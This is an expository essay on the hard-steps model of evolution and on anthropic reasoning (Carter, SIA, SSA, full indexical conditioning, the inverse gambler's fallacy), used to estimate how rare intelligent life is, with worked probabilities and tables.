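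Let T be the time a planet stays habitable and τ the average wait for a hard step. As in Whitmire's calculation for the origin of life, a step with a constant yearly chance happens by time t with probability 1 - e^(-t/τ), which is very close to t/τ when τ is much longer than T. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly

P(all n steps by t) ≈ t^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × ... × τₙ)

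With one hard step, twice the time gives twice the chance of success. With three, it gives eight times the chance, so most successes come late. We could only find ourselves on a planet that completed the series before T, so we divide by the chance of doing that. The average waits cancel out:

P(done by t | done by T) = (t/T)^n

The average date of success is then

∫₀ᵀ t × (n t^(n-1) / T^n) dt = nT / (n + 1)

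This leaves T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. With one hard step, a successful planet has on average half its time left, and with four it has a fifth. Dividing the average time taken by the average time left gives n, so the same division for Earth gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps:

n ≈ time taken / time left

Because the waits cancelled out, this estimate gives the number of hard steps but not how hard they were. Our Galaxy has 60 billion habitable-zone planets. If intelligence required one hard step, with an average wait a trillion times a planet's habitable lifetime, the expected number of intelligent species among them would be 0.06. If it required five hard steps, each with an average wait ten times that lifetime, the expected number would be roughly 5,000.

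### How many hard steps?

In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. On that assumption, about as much time remained as intelligence had taken to evolve, so one or two hard steps fitted well and each further step made the fit worse. This surprised him, because the fossil record seemed to show a long series of improbable advances, such as the placenta. He suggested that many of these advances might have been unnecessary, since there is no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have founded a civilisation, or that the climate might become unfavourable long before the Sun ran out of fuel.

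Climate researchers later found support for the second explanation. The Sun brightens as it ages, and on a warmer Earth, rocks should react faster with carbon dioxide and remove it from the air. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated in 1992 that plants would run short of carbon dioxide in about 0.9 billion years. If Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago, when water was already flowing on its surface, dividing 4.4 by the 0.9 billion years left gives about 4.9 hard steps. Using a similar figure for the time left, Carter raised his estimate in 2007 to between four and eight, and preferred five or six. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson's best guess in 2008 was four.

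The estimate has since fallen. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cite recent evidence that warming speeds up the removal of carbon dioxide much less than earlier models assumed. In their model, plants therefore don't run out of carbon dioxide and survive until the heat kills them, up to 1.86 billion years from now. They put the limit for plants at 65°C because one hot-spring grass, helped by a fungus, can stay healthy through weeks of daily exposure to that temperature. Dividing 4.4 by 1.86 gives about 2.4, so they suggest two or three hard steps. They add that intelligent life could be extremely rare even with only one hard step.

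Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a three-dimensional climate model to study two extremes. If carbon dioxide falls just fast enough to offset the brightening Sun, it reaches the usual lower limit for plants in 1.35 billion years. If carbon dioxide stays constant, the land becomes too hot for any plants in 1.87 billion years. They also cite a different three-dimensional model in which Earth starts to lose its oceans in a runaway greenhouse after only 1.1 billion years, so the time left is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

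| Time left (billion years) | Time taken / time left | Chance of having at least this long left, with five hard steps | Chance of having at most this long left, with one hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (until the Sun's hydrogen runs low) | 0.8 | 2% | 56% |
| 1.86 | 2.4 | 17% | 30% |
| 1.35 | 3.3 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 39% | 17% |

All the newer estimates of the time left are compatible with either one hard step or five. Even with 0.9 billion years left, the figure that best fits five hard steps, the Bayes factor for five over one is only 2.4. Carter accepted that the date of our arrival was weak evidence about the number of steps, and wrote that two would be a better bet if Earth had 2 billion years or more left. The most recent estimates are close to 2 billion years.

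### Why the steps should be evenly spaced

The dates of the earlier steps provide another test. In 1998 Robin Hanson showed that, on planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. Suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence requires two hard steps, with average waits of 100 billion and 10 trillion years. On the rare planets where both happen in time, each step takes 2 billion years on average, leaving an average of 2 billion habitable years.

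This holds even though one step is a hundred times harder than the other, because when the average wait for a step is far longer than the time available, the chance of it happening hardly changes from one year to the next. On planets where all the steps happen, their dates are therefore scattered at random across the available time. Making a step harder reduces the number of planets on which it happens, but does not change when it tends to happen on those planets. On average, n random dates divide the available time into n + 1 equal parts, and the last part is the time left after the final step.

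Carter compared this prediction with a list of transitions by the palaeontologist William Schopf. Photosynthesising bacteria appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and eukaryotes, whose cells have nuclei, were present by 1.8 billion years ago and perhaps by 2.5 billion. Sexual reproduction followed about 1.2 billion years ago and large animals about 0.6 billion. Counting humans as the last step, the average gap is about 0.8 billion years, close to the 1 billion that Carter thought Earth had left. If the origin of life was hard, it would be a sixth step.

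Critics of the model accept that the fit looks good. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of eukaryotes, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The average interval is 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

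That is more regular than we would expect from the model, which predicts even spacing only on average. If five dates fall at random, there is only a 10% chance that the longest of the four gaps between them is at most three times the shortest. The people who compile these lists know roughly when everything happened and have many events to choose from, so their choices may explain some of the regularity.

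### What the dates imply about difficulty

In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall used the dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth, such as the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence, to estimate the expected wait for each. They started from priors meant to favour no particular rate and applied Bayes' theorem, taking it as given that all the transitions had happened while Earth was habitable. They found that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. If intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions, it should therefore be very rare.

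A simplified case with a single step shows where this result comes from. Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.3 billion years and the step happens after 4.4 billion. Given that the step happens while Earth is habitable, a date this late is about 600 times less probable if the average wait is half a billion years than if it is vastly longer than Earth's lifetime. But average waits of 50 billion and 50 trillion years make that date almost equally probable. Such dates are strong evidence against short waits but set no upper limit on long ones, so the order of magnitude we estimate for the average wait depends mostly on how long a wait the prior allows.

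The result also depends on taking our success as given. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) would consider long waits less probable, because they lead to fewer observers. In the same example with a log-uniform prior, the most favoured average wait would be 4.4 billion years, with about a one in a thousand chance of an average wait more than a thousand times that long. The timetable supports extreme rarity only for people who, like Carter, reject SIA.

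Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues listed what could overturn their conclusion: strong priors against rare transitions, evidence that the transitions happened much earlier or more than once, or another explanation of why they took hundreds of millions of years. Critics of the hard-steps model have tried to provide such an explanation.

### Could the timescales be linked?

In 1999 the astrophysicist Mario Livio questioned Carter's assumption that the time evolution takes is unrelated to the lifetime of the star. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, 2009) summarises his argument. Ultraviolet light damages proteins and DNA, so life on land may need a protective ozone layer, which forms from oxygen. A star's mass affects both its lifetime and how much ultraviolet light it gives off, and that light affects how fast oxygen builds up on its planets. The time evolution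 takes could therefore vary with the star's lifetime.

A link of this kind weakens Carter's argument but does not by itself explain the match. Two times can rise and fall together even if one is always a thousand times longer than the other. Carter also doubted that a star could explain why oxygen became plentiful on Earth so recently. He preferred Schopf's view that living things raised the oxygen level themselves, partly through the burial of their remains, which kept carbon from recombining with oxygen. On that view, the rise of oxygen would be a hard step or the result of one.

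Ćirković and colleagues suggest that gamma-ray bursts may make planets like ours "rare in time, not in space". These enormous explosions, caused by collapsing or colliding stars, were more frequent in the past and may be able to kill complex life across much of the Galaxy. If they repeatedly set evolution back, many planets might be reaching intelligence only now, at about the same time as Earth.

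They illustrate this with a simulation of a million planets in a galaxy 12 billion years old. Each burst has some chance of resetting evolution on each planet. When that chance is high, the number of planets that have produced intelligence stays constant for about a billion years at a time and then jumps. This shows that bursts could synchronise planets, but the simulation assumes that intelligence is common. It draws the time each planet needs to produce intelligence from a log-uniform distribution between 10^8 and 10^16 years, so about a quarter of the planets need less time than the galaxy's age. Resets also don't explain the delay on Earth, where life has persisted for more than 3 billion years.

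They also object that Carter's argument treats evolution as a steady ascent towards intelligence, and point out that nobody would say evolution ascends towards shells with a particular spiral angle. But the model doesn't need an ascent. If a trait has a small, constant chance of evolving each year, the chance that it has evolved at least once grows with time, whether the trait is intelligence or a spiral shell.

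They also quote P. A. Wilson, who argued in 1994 that a single case, which wasn't even chosen at random, can't tell us much about how long evolution takes on average. This overstates the problem if the chance of success is constant, because a wait of 40 times the average would then be almost impossible. The objection is much stronger if something on Earth prevented intelligence from evolving for most of those 4 billion years.

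### Did evolution have to wait for the planet?

Carter rejected a short average wait for intelligent life because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geology provides one. The air had almost no oxygen before about 2.4 billion years ago. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level. By this reckoning, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

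If we count from when humans became possible, and that was 0.4 billion years ago with 1.86 billion years left, the time taken divided by the time left is only 0.2. A single hard step since then would have come this early 18% of the time, and two would have done so 3% of the time. Our late arrival is then no longer a reason to believe in hard steps after the rise of oxygen, although there could still have been hard steps before it.

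Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps were really unique. In 1986, John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten hard steps, requiring each to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The amoeba *Paulinella* independently acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. It has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised it as a second case.

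A probable step could also happen only once if the first organisms to take it prevent others from doing so. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the same chemistry. The oxygen then destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily have started again. Mills and colleagues describe this as "pulling up the ladder".

These possibilities mean that a step having happened only once is weak evidence that it was improbable, but they are not evidence that the steps were likely. Carter's original argument did not depend on the steps being unique, since he reasoned from the date when intelligence appeared. It matters more whether the environmental changes were themselves likely to happen in time.

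Mills and colleagues think the rise of oxygen may have been likely. In some models, once bacteria release oxygen, it is bound to reach modern levels eventually. It may have begun to accumulate within about 100,000 years, or only after hundreds of millions of years, when the cooling of Earth's interior had changed volcanoes or the crust. They accept that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

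Carter's reasoning therefore also applies to oxygen. If planets usually accumulate enough of it quickly, it is strange that Earth took 4 billion years. If they usually need far longer than their stars allow, intelligence that depends on oxygen is still rare. The remaining possibility is that the usual time is close to the time available. Carter rejected this kind of coincidence, but it is easier to accept here because geologists already know that a planet like Earth takes billions of years to cool. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether Earth's environment changed unusually quickly or slowly, and say they have not disproved the hard-steps model.

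### What geologists could look for

A second, independent origin of one of the steps would be the most direct evidence that the step is not hard. If a step takes, on average, a hundred times as long as a planet stays habitable, the chance that it happens again after the first time is below 1%. Mills and colleagues suggest re-examining fossils from 2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago that palaeontologists have tentatively classified as eukaryotes. Some may come from separate mergers of simpler cells that left no living descendants.

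Geologists could also measure how long each step took once the environment allowed it. If conditions allowed a step for a billion years and it came in the first 50 million, a hard step would have about a 5% chance of coming that early. The date would fit much better with a model in which steps happen soon after conditions allow them. A delay of many hundreds of millions of years would favour a hard step, unless some other condition was still missing.

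The evidence for animals is divided. They may need as little as 0.1% to 1% of today's oxygen. Some estimates suggest the atmosphere passed that level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, while others suggest it did so only around the time animals evolved. Even with enough oxygen for animals to survive, low levels might have kept their bodies small. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells evolved to be much larger with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. This result may not apply to the ancestors of animals, which, unlike yeast, could probably move water past their cells.

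A lack of oxygen can't explain the dates of the first two candidates, because life and photosynthesis both began before there was much oxygen. Some chemical evidence from ancient rocks suggests that the early oceans were hotter than 70°C, close to the upper limit for photosynthesising bacteria today. If so, such bacteria may not have been able to evolve until the water cooled. But many climate modellers think the oceans were between 0 and 40°C. If they are right, the delay must have some cause other than heat, such as a shortage of land and fresh water or a hard step.

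## Whether the evidence is that someone exists or that we exist

The fair-sample view, Carter's view, Whitmire's view and the self-indication assumption (SIA) differ on the likelihood of our evidence. To see how much depends on this, suppose there are ten billion places, about a sixth of the number of habitable-zone planets in our Galaxy, and three equally probable hypotheses about the success probability, p. If intelligence is *common*, p is one in a hundred and the expected number of intelligent species is 100 million. If it is *scarce*, p is one in a billion and the expected number is ten. If it is *very rare*, p is one in a trillion and the expected number is 0.01.

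| What we take the evidence to be | Likelihood | Common | Scarce | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What every observer must find | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| An intelligent species exists somewhere | 1 - (1 - p)^N | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| A place picked at random succeeded | p | 99.99999% | 0.00001% | 0.00000001% |
| I exist, and SIA applies | proportional to Np | 99.99999% | 0.00001% | 0.00000001% |

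Either of the first two rows can fit Carter's view, depending on whether the prior odds already take into account that observers exist. The fair-sample view and Whitmire's argument about the origin of life both use p. SIA gives the same percentages as a random pick only because all three hypotheses assume the same number of places.

If the evidence is that an intelligent species exists somewhere, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one other does too. But we can't infer from this evidence whether to expect ten species or 100 million.

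### Counting universes or counting species

How we describe the evidence matters even when we know p. If the expected number of intelligent species is 1, the chance that there is another is 42% when we know only that one arose somewhere, but 63% when we know that one arose at a place named in advance.

To see why, imagine a thousand universes, in each of which the expected number of intelligent species is 1. On average, 368 of them have no intelligent species, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Of the 632 universes with any intelligent species, 264, or 42%, have more than one. But the thousand universes have about a thousand intelligent species in total, of which 368 are alone in their universe and 632, or 63%, share it with at least one other.

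Naming a place in advance has the same effect as weighting each universe by its number of species, because a universe with three species is three times as likely to have one at the named place as a universe with one. SIA also gives 63%, since it weights each universe by its number of observers. The lower figure is right for someone who knows only that a universe is inhabited. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which kind of knowledge our own existence gives us, though mostly about universes rather than planets.

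### The inverse gambler's fallacy

*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) compares inferring many universes from life-friendly constants of nature to a mistake about dice. A gambler is about to bet on how many times people have rolled a pair of dice that evening, and asks to see one roll first. It comes up double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls. But the chance of a double six on *this* roll was 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it, so he has learned nothing about their number.

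Hacking criticized the theory that universes follow one another in time. Roger White extended the charge in 2000 to universes that exist side by side. APA's *The fine tuning argument against the multiverse* (2023) explains White's point with people rolling dice all over a campus. Having more people makes it more likely that somebody rolls a double six, but it doesn't affect your own roll.

White accepted that many universes would make it more likely that *some* universe has life. But he argued that we know the more specific fact that *this* universe has life, and that we can't set it aside in favour of the vaguer one. Suppose you feel sick this morning and someone suggests that Adam may have got drunk last night. Your own sickness is no evidence that Adam got drunk, though you would have had some evidence if you had heard only that somebody was sick.

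A common reply is that it matters how the gambler came to see the roll. Suppose a doorman keeps him outside until somebody rolls a double six. He has a 3% chance of getting in if there is only one roll, and a 94% chance if there are a hundred. Once inside, he should favour a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1. Defenders of the inference to many universes think we are like this gambler, because we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life.

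*Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument* (Friederich 2018) describes two urn examples that philosophers have used to argue about this. In Darren Bradley's example, an urn contains either one ball or two, each with an even chance of being small, and has a hole that lets only small balls through. A small ball comes out with probability 1/2 if there is one ball and 3/4 if there are two, so seeing a small ball come out favours two balls over one by 3 to 2. Klaas Landsman instead imagines an unknown number of urns with one ball in each, and an observer who can see only one particular urn. If a small ball comes out of it, she learns nothing about how many other urns there are.

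Bradley's urn is the better comparison if we should reason as though we could have lived in another universe, and Landsman's is better if we could only have lived in this one. White thinks it irrational to reason as though we could have lived elsewhere, while Bradley and others see no good reason not to. Friederich suspects that accepted standards of rationality may not settle the matter.

Inferring many cases from one can seem unreasonable even when there is a selection effect. Conscience and Consciousness' *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes Jane, whose doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she came from, and got the five sixes required. Jane could not have observed any other result, yet it seems wrong for her to conclude that many other doctors have been rolling dice and mostly failing.

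Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, accept White's rule about specific evidence but deny that it leads to his conclusion. They imagine either one universe, stamped "Universe One" on the outside, or two, stamped "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Universe One is equally likely to have life in both cases. But the people inside can't see the stamp, and they would have said "this universe" whichever one they lived in. So it doesn't follow that life in "this universe" is equally likely in both cases.

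They then compare one universe with four, where each universe has a 10% chance of containing an observer. Three leading rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world, including SIA, favour four universes by between 3.4 and 4 to 1. White objected that SIA would favour many universes even if every universe were certain to contain life. That is true of SIA, but under the other two rules the strength of the evidence depends on how improbable life is. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) also concludes that Hacking identified a real fallacy, but that arguments for many universes don't commit it.

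### From universes to planets

In the debate about universes, both sides assume that life is improbable in any one universe, but they disagree about how many universes there are. The uncertainty is reversed for planets, because astronomers can estimate the number of places but nobody knows p.

Friederich considers a "this planet" objection modelled on White's. Earth has the right size, temperature and chemistry for life. One explanation is that there are very many planets, a few of which were bound to be suitable, and that we had to be on one of those. An objector could reply that other planets do nothing to make *this* one suitable, so Earth was just lucky. If Earth's suitability were our only evidence for other planets, this would be a coherent reason not to infer that they exist. But telescopes have found other planets, so the two sides have little to disagree about in practice.

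That removes the disagreement about the number of planets, but the same disagreement arises about p. The table shows how many times more probable each kind of evidence becomes when we multiply either the number of places or p by ten.

| Evidence | Ten times as many places | Ten times the success probability |
|---|---|---|
| This place succeeded | 1 | 10 |
| Some place succeeded, if Np is far below 1 | about 10 | about 10 |
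| Some place succeeded, if Np is far above 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| I exist, and SIA applies | 10 | 10 |

White insists that our evidence is about *this* universe, so our existence is not evidence of many universes. If our evidence is likewise about *this* planet, our existence is very strong evidence that p is high, because intelligence was ten million times more likely to arise here if it is common than if it is scarce. So someone who rejects the inference to many universes for White's reason, and reasons about planets in the same way, should be very optimistic about intelligence elsewhere.

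A small ball comes out of both urns, but it is strong evidence about the proportion of small balls only in Landsman's. If Bradley's urn has ten billion balls, a small one is almost certain to come out whether one ball in a hundred is small or one in a billion, so seeing it gives us almost no reason to favour either proportion. A small ball from Landsman's single urn would favour one in a hundred by ten million to one.

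Jane's position also changes if she knows that every doctor follows the same rule, but not whether it requires five sixes or only an even number on one die. Treating her own doctor's success as the evidence is what made the inference to many doctors a fallacy. If she treats it as the evidence here, she should favour the easier rule by 3,888 to 1.

White's argument therefore doesn't support Carter's conclusion that we can't tell whether intelligence is common or scarce. Carter needs the opposite assumption, that we should reason as though we could have found ourselves on any planet where an intelligent species arose.

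### When survival is evidence

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could tell himself that if they had hit him, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it, so there is nothing to explain. Leslie thought this absurd, because the prisoner has excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

Elliott Sober argued that people who infer a designer from the constants of nature forget that nobody could have observed constants that rule out life. Given that we exist, the constants had to allow life whether or not anybody chose them. When critics raised the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad, Sober applied the same rule and held that a bystander could learn something from the prisoner's survival, but the prisoner could not. Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober was confused about which facts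 to treat as background. If the prisoner assumes from the start that he survives, he ignores what he has just learned.

Weisberg is right about the prisoner. Suppose six marksmen each accidentally miss one shot in ten. All six would miss by accident one time in a million, so the prisoner's survival favours a deliberate miss by a million to one. The same would hold if a billion other prisoners had faced squads that day. He was alive before the shots and could have asked about his own chances, so he is like a place named in advance.

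We did not exist before intelligence evolved on Earth, so our case may differ from the firing squad case. To test whether this matters, suppose the squad fired at your grandmother before she had any children. If they had hit her, you would never have existed. Her survival still looks like strong evidence that they meant to miss, so evidence doesn't require an observer who existed beforehand. This counts against any rule that gives survival a likelihood of 1 without adjusting the prior odds. Using the likelihood that *somebody* exists gives the right answer here, because with only one trial it equals p.

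Now suppose that every woman in the world, a billion of them, had to face such a squad before having children, and that either all the squads had orders to miss or none did. Without such orders, about a thousand women would have survived by luck, and everyone born since would be descended from them. On either hypothesis, there would almost certainly be people wondering why their ancestors survived. It is no longer obvious whether they should conclude that the squads had orders to miss, and this version is much closer to the case of planets. Leslie's example shows that survival can be evidence, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when there were enough trials to make some survivors almost certain.

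### How precisely to describe "someone"

Li and Wang (2007), in *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence*, proposed comparing cosmological theories by the likelihood that observers exist at all. This is 1 - (1 - p)^n, where n is the number of galaxies and p is the chance that observers appear in each. They preferred this to weighting theories by the number of observers, partly because random fluctuations might produce infinitely many *freak observers* if the universe expands for ever. Weighting by numbers would make a theory with infinitely many of these beat every theory with a finite population. Their formula avoids this because its value can't exceed 1.

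They also argued that weighting by numbers is wrong because humans could live on a planet larger than Earth, which could hold more people. This argument is weaker. It may suggest that we aren't typical of the observers in our universe, but it doesn't show how to weigh one possible universe against another.

Li and Wang say that p should be the chance of human beings arising, rather than any kind of intelligence. This works for the vast universes they had in mind, where even humans would be almost certain to arise somewhere, but it causes a problem if there are only ten billion places. Suppose one intelligent species in a trillion would count as human. Even if intelligence is common, the expected number of human species is only 0.0001. At such low values the formula is almost exactly proportional to p, so the hypothesis that intelligence is common again gets 99.99999% of the probability.

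The evidence that "someone" exists therefore supports different answers depending on how much we say about that person. Isaacs and colleagues give the extreme example of somebody reading a 410-page book of random letters. Suppose there is either one universe or 10^100 universes, and the larger number has a prior probability of one in a million. Learning that somebody, somewhere, reads exactly that text makes the larger number almost certain, because the text is much more likely to appear if there are more universes. The same would be true of nearly any book, or any sufficiently detailed experience.

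Describing the evidence too weakly also causes problems. In an example adapted from Ruth Weintraub, a fair coin decides what three people see. If it lands heads, one person sees a red light and two see a green one. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. You see red, which should make tails twice as probable as heads. But the fact that *somebody* sees red is no evidence about the coin, since it was certain either way.

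### Reasoning as a random observer

The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), which *Anthropic bias* (Bostrom, 2002) made well known, deals with both problems. Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from a reference class of observers who actually exist. In the example of the lights, a random person has a 1/3 chance of seeing red after heads and a 2/3 chance after tails, so if you see red, tails is twice as probable as heads. The book of random letters is no longer evidence of many universes, because more universes would also contain more readers of other books, so the proportion who read this one would stay about the same.

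SSA and SIA can favor different hypotheses. Isaacs and colleagues describe one world with a single person, who is in a black room, and another with three people, two in black rooms and one in a white room. The two worlds are initially equally probable, and you learn that you are in a black room. Under SIA, the larger world then has probability 2/3, because it has twice as many people in your situation. Under SSA, its probability is 2/5, because everyone in the smaller world is in your situation but only two-thirds of the people in the larger one are.

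If the reference class consists of members of intelligent species, SSA supports Carter. However many intelligent species there are, each lives in a place that succeeded, so a random member was certain to find themselves in one. Our existence is then evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers. In the example with ten billion places, the probabilities are 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.5%.

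One drawback of SSA is that it leads to the doomsday argument. Another is that nobody has settled who belongs in the reference class. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether it should include only humans, or also pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers. SIA avoids this question because it counts only observers whose evidence matches yours.

### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer and colleagues believe they have a method that solves this problem. They call it *full indexical conditioning* (FIC), a name they take from a possibility that Neal mentioned but did not adopt. FIC takes the likelihood from Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) and multiplies it by the probability of selecting you from among all the observers:

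likelihood = P(someone with my memories exists) × P(that person is selected, given that they exist)

Suppose a universe contains M observers, each with a tiny chance, ε, of having exactly your memories. A larger population makes it more likely that someone like you exists (the existence term, Mε), but less likely by the same factor that a random selection would pick that person (the selection term, 1/M). The product of the two terms is ε, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the number of observers unless there are none, in which case it is zero.

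A theory about p doesn't give an exact value of M, so Brewer and colleagues average over the possible values:

likelihood = ε × P(M is at least 1) = ε × (1 - (1 - p)^N)

ε is the same for every theory, so it does not affect the comparison, which depends only on the chance that an intelligent species exists somewhere. This is Li and Wang's formula, but without the problem of deciding how precisely to describe "someone", because a more detailed description reduces ε equally under every theory.

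Brewer and colleagues compare this to running a computer simulation of a universe that may or may not produce beings. If it does, the program picks one at random and prints its details. A simulation with ten beings and one with a billion both print one set of details, so we can't tell which one we ran just from having a printout.

They defend their treatment of reference classes with an example about countries. Alice was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live in any country. If the reference class is everyone in Wales and the United States, the likelihood that she was born in Wales is the Welsh share of that group. If she started out treating every possible share as equally probable, her probability that Wales has more people than the United States rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Her conclusion is wrong but reasonable for someone who knows so little.

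Now suppose she enlarges the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood becomes the Welsh share of this larger group:

Welsh share of the total = Welsh share of the UK × UK share of the total

If Alice's opinions about the two shares on the right are independent, she learns the same thing about the Welsh share of the UK as she would if her class were the UK alone. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They admit that a class can be too small. If it contains only Alice, the selection term becomes 1 and FIC turns into FNC, which they reject.

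### Does a larger class leave the answer alone?

Brewer and colleagues say that a reference class need not consist of conscious beings, since we can reason from one rock to rocks in general. We can test their claim by reasoning from Earth to places in general. Let ε now be the chance that a successful place matches Earth in every detail. The chance that such a place exists is Npε, and the chance of selecting it from all N places is 1/N. The product is pε, so the likelihood is proportional to p. Enlarging the reference class from observers to places raises the probability that intelligence is common from 49.8% to 99.99999%.

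The defence that worked for Wales doesn't work here. Moving to a larger class multiplies the likelihood by the old class's share of the new one. For Alice, that share was the UK's share of a larger population, which didn't depend on how many British people are Welsh. For us, it is the share of places that have observers, which is almost the same as p.

Their condition that the class must be large enough seems to favour the larger class. They say that if Alice wants to know what proportion of people in the UK are Welsh, her class must be at least as large as the UK population. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to know what proportion of places produce an intelligent species needs a class that includes all the places, even those that produce none.

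Brewer and colleagues could reply that a place without observers contains no memories or reasoning, so nobody could have turned out to be there. This is a good reason to leave such places out of the class, but it is Carter's original reason, and FIC assumes it rather than proving it. White's supporters would say that Earth existed before anyone lived on it and might never have produced intelligence, so places where intelligence never arose do belong in the class.

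The problem remains if we restrict the class to beings with minds. Suppose a billion of the ten billion places have animals with feelings and memories, whether intelligence is common, scarce or very rare. If the class includes these animals, and they greatly outnumber the members of intelligent species, the selection term is almost the same on all three hypotheses. The existence term is still proportional to p, so the hypothesis that intelligence is common again gets nearly all the probability. Brewer and colleagues warn that FIC can produce this kind of result if the class is too small, but here it happens because the class is large.

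We could exclude animals because they can't ask how common intelligence is. The probabilities would then return to 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.5%, but only because we chose who belongs in the class. We can use FIC to calculate the answer after making that choice, but the choice can change the odds between common and scarce intelligence by a factor of ten million.

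## How prior assumptions and the size of the universe change the answer

If Carter is right, our existence is evidence only against values of the success probability, p, that are well below 1/N. Over the remaining values, the posterior has the same shape as the prior, so people who disagreed at the start will still disagree.

### What lies beyond the observable universe

The log-uniform prior for p from 10^-40 to 1 covers 40 factors of ten. If the observable universe is all there is and has 10^22 places, our existence removes nearly all the probability from values below 10^-22, which leaves 22 factors of ten. If our Galaxy has 10^10 places, we are probably alone in it if p is below 10^-10. That is true of 12 of the remaining 22 factors of ten, so the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is roughly 12/22, or 55%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe is only about 2%, as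 before.

Suppose that the universe extends far beyond the part we can see, with 10^100 places in total. Even if p is 10^-40, we should expect 10^60 intelligent species, so our existence doesn't rule out any part of the prior. We are probably alone in the observable part if p is below 10^-22. That range covers 18 of the prior's 40 factors of ten, or 45%. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rises to about 75%.

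The larger universe almost certainly contains other intelligent species, but they may be extremely far away. If p were 10^-40, there would be one intelligent species for every 10^18 regions the size of the observable universe.

The lowest value in the prior is arbitrary, and it matters only in the larger universe.

| Lowest value of p in the prior | Chance we are alone in the observable universe, if nothing lies beyond it | The same, if the whole universe is vastly larger |
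|---|---|---|
| 10^-25 | 2% | 12% |
| 10^-40 | 2% | 45% |
| 10^-100 | 2% | 78% |

Someone who is unsure about the size of the universe can average the two cases. With the prior that starts at 10^-40, the chance that anybody would exist is about 56% in the smaller universe and 100% in the larger one. If the two sizes were equally probable beforehand, our existence raises the probability of the larger one to 64%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is about 29%.

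All this assumes that we could have found ourselves in any region. Someone who applied White's rule to regions would say the evidence is that *our* region has an intelligent species, and would keep the 2% figure whatever lay beyond our region.

### Life by chance in a very large universe

Cosmologists think that the universe is much larger than the part we can see. Their leading explanation of why it looks so uniform is *inflation*, a burst of exponential expansion in its first moments. In *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, Totani (2020) calculates how improbable the origin of life could be and still happen somewhere in such a universe. To explain the uniformity, inflation must have stretched distances by a factor of at least about e^60. If it had stopped at that factor, the uniform region would be about the size of the observable universe, which has about 10^22 stars. Totani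 thinks it would be an odd coincidence if inflation had lasted only just long enough. If it lasted twice as long, the region has about 10^100 stars, and if it lasted three times as long, about 10^178.

The calculation assumes that life began with a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that could copy itself. Biologists have some hope of finding such a strand with 40 to 60 units, though the RNA strands they have made that can build other RNA are more than 100 units long. Totani supposes that units joined the strand one at a time, at random. For a strand of length l, the number of stars needed to expect one success is then about

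l! × 4^l / (5 × 10^32)

The factor l! is there because longer strands are much rarer than short ones, and the factor 4^l because RNA has four kinds of unit and Totani assumes that only one sequence works. The divisor is the number of chances per star, based on guesses about the supply of raw material and on half a billion years of yearly cycles.

| Region | Number of stars | Longest strand to expect once |
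|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 21 units |
| Our Galaxy | 10^11 | 27 units |
| Observable universe | 10^22 | 32 units |
| Inflation lasting twice the minimum | 10^100 | 66 units |
| Inflation lasting three times the minimum | 10^178 | 97 units |

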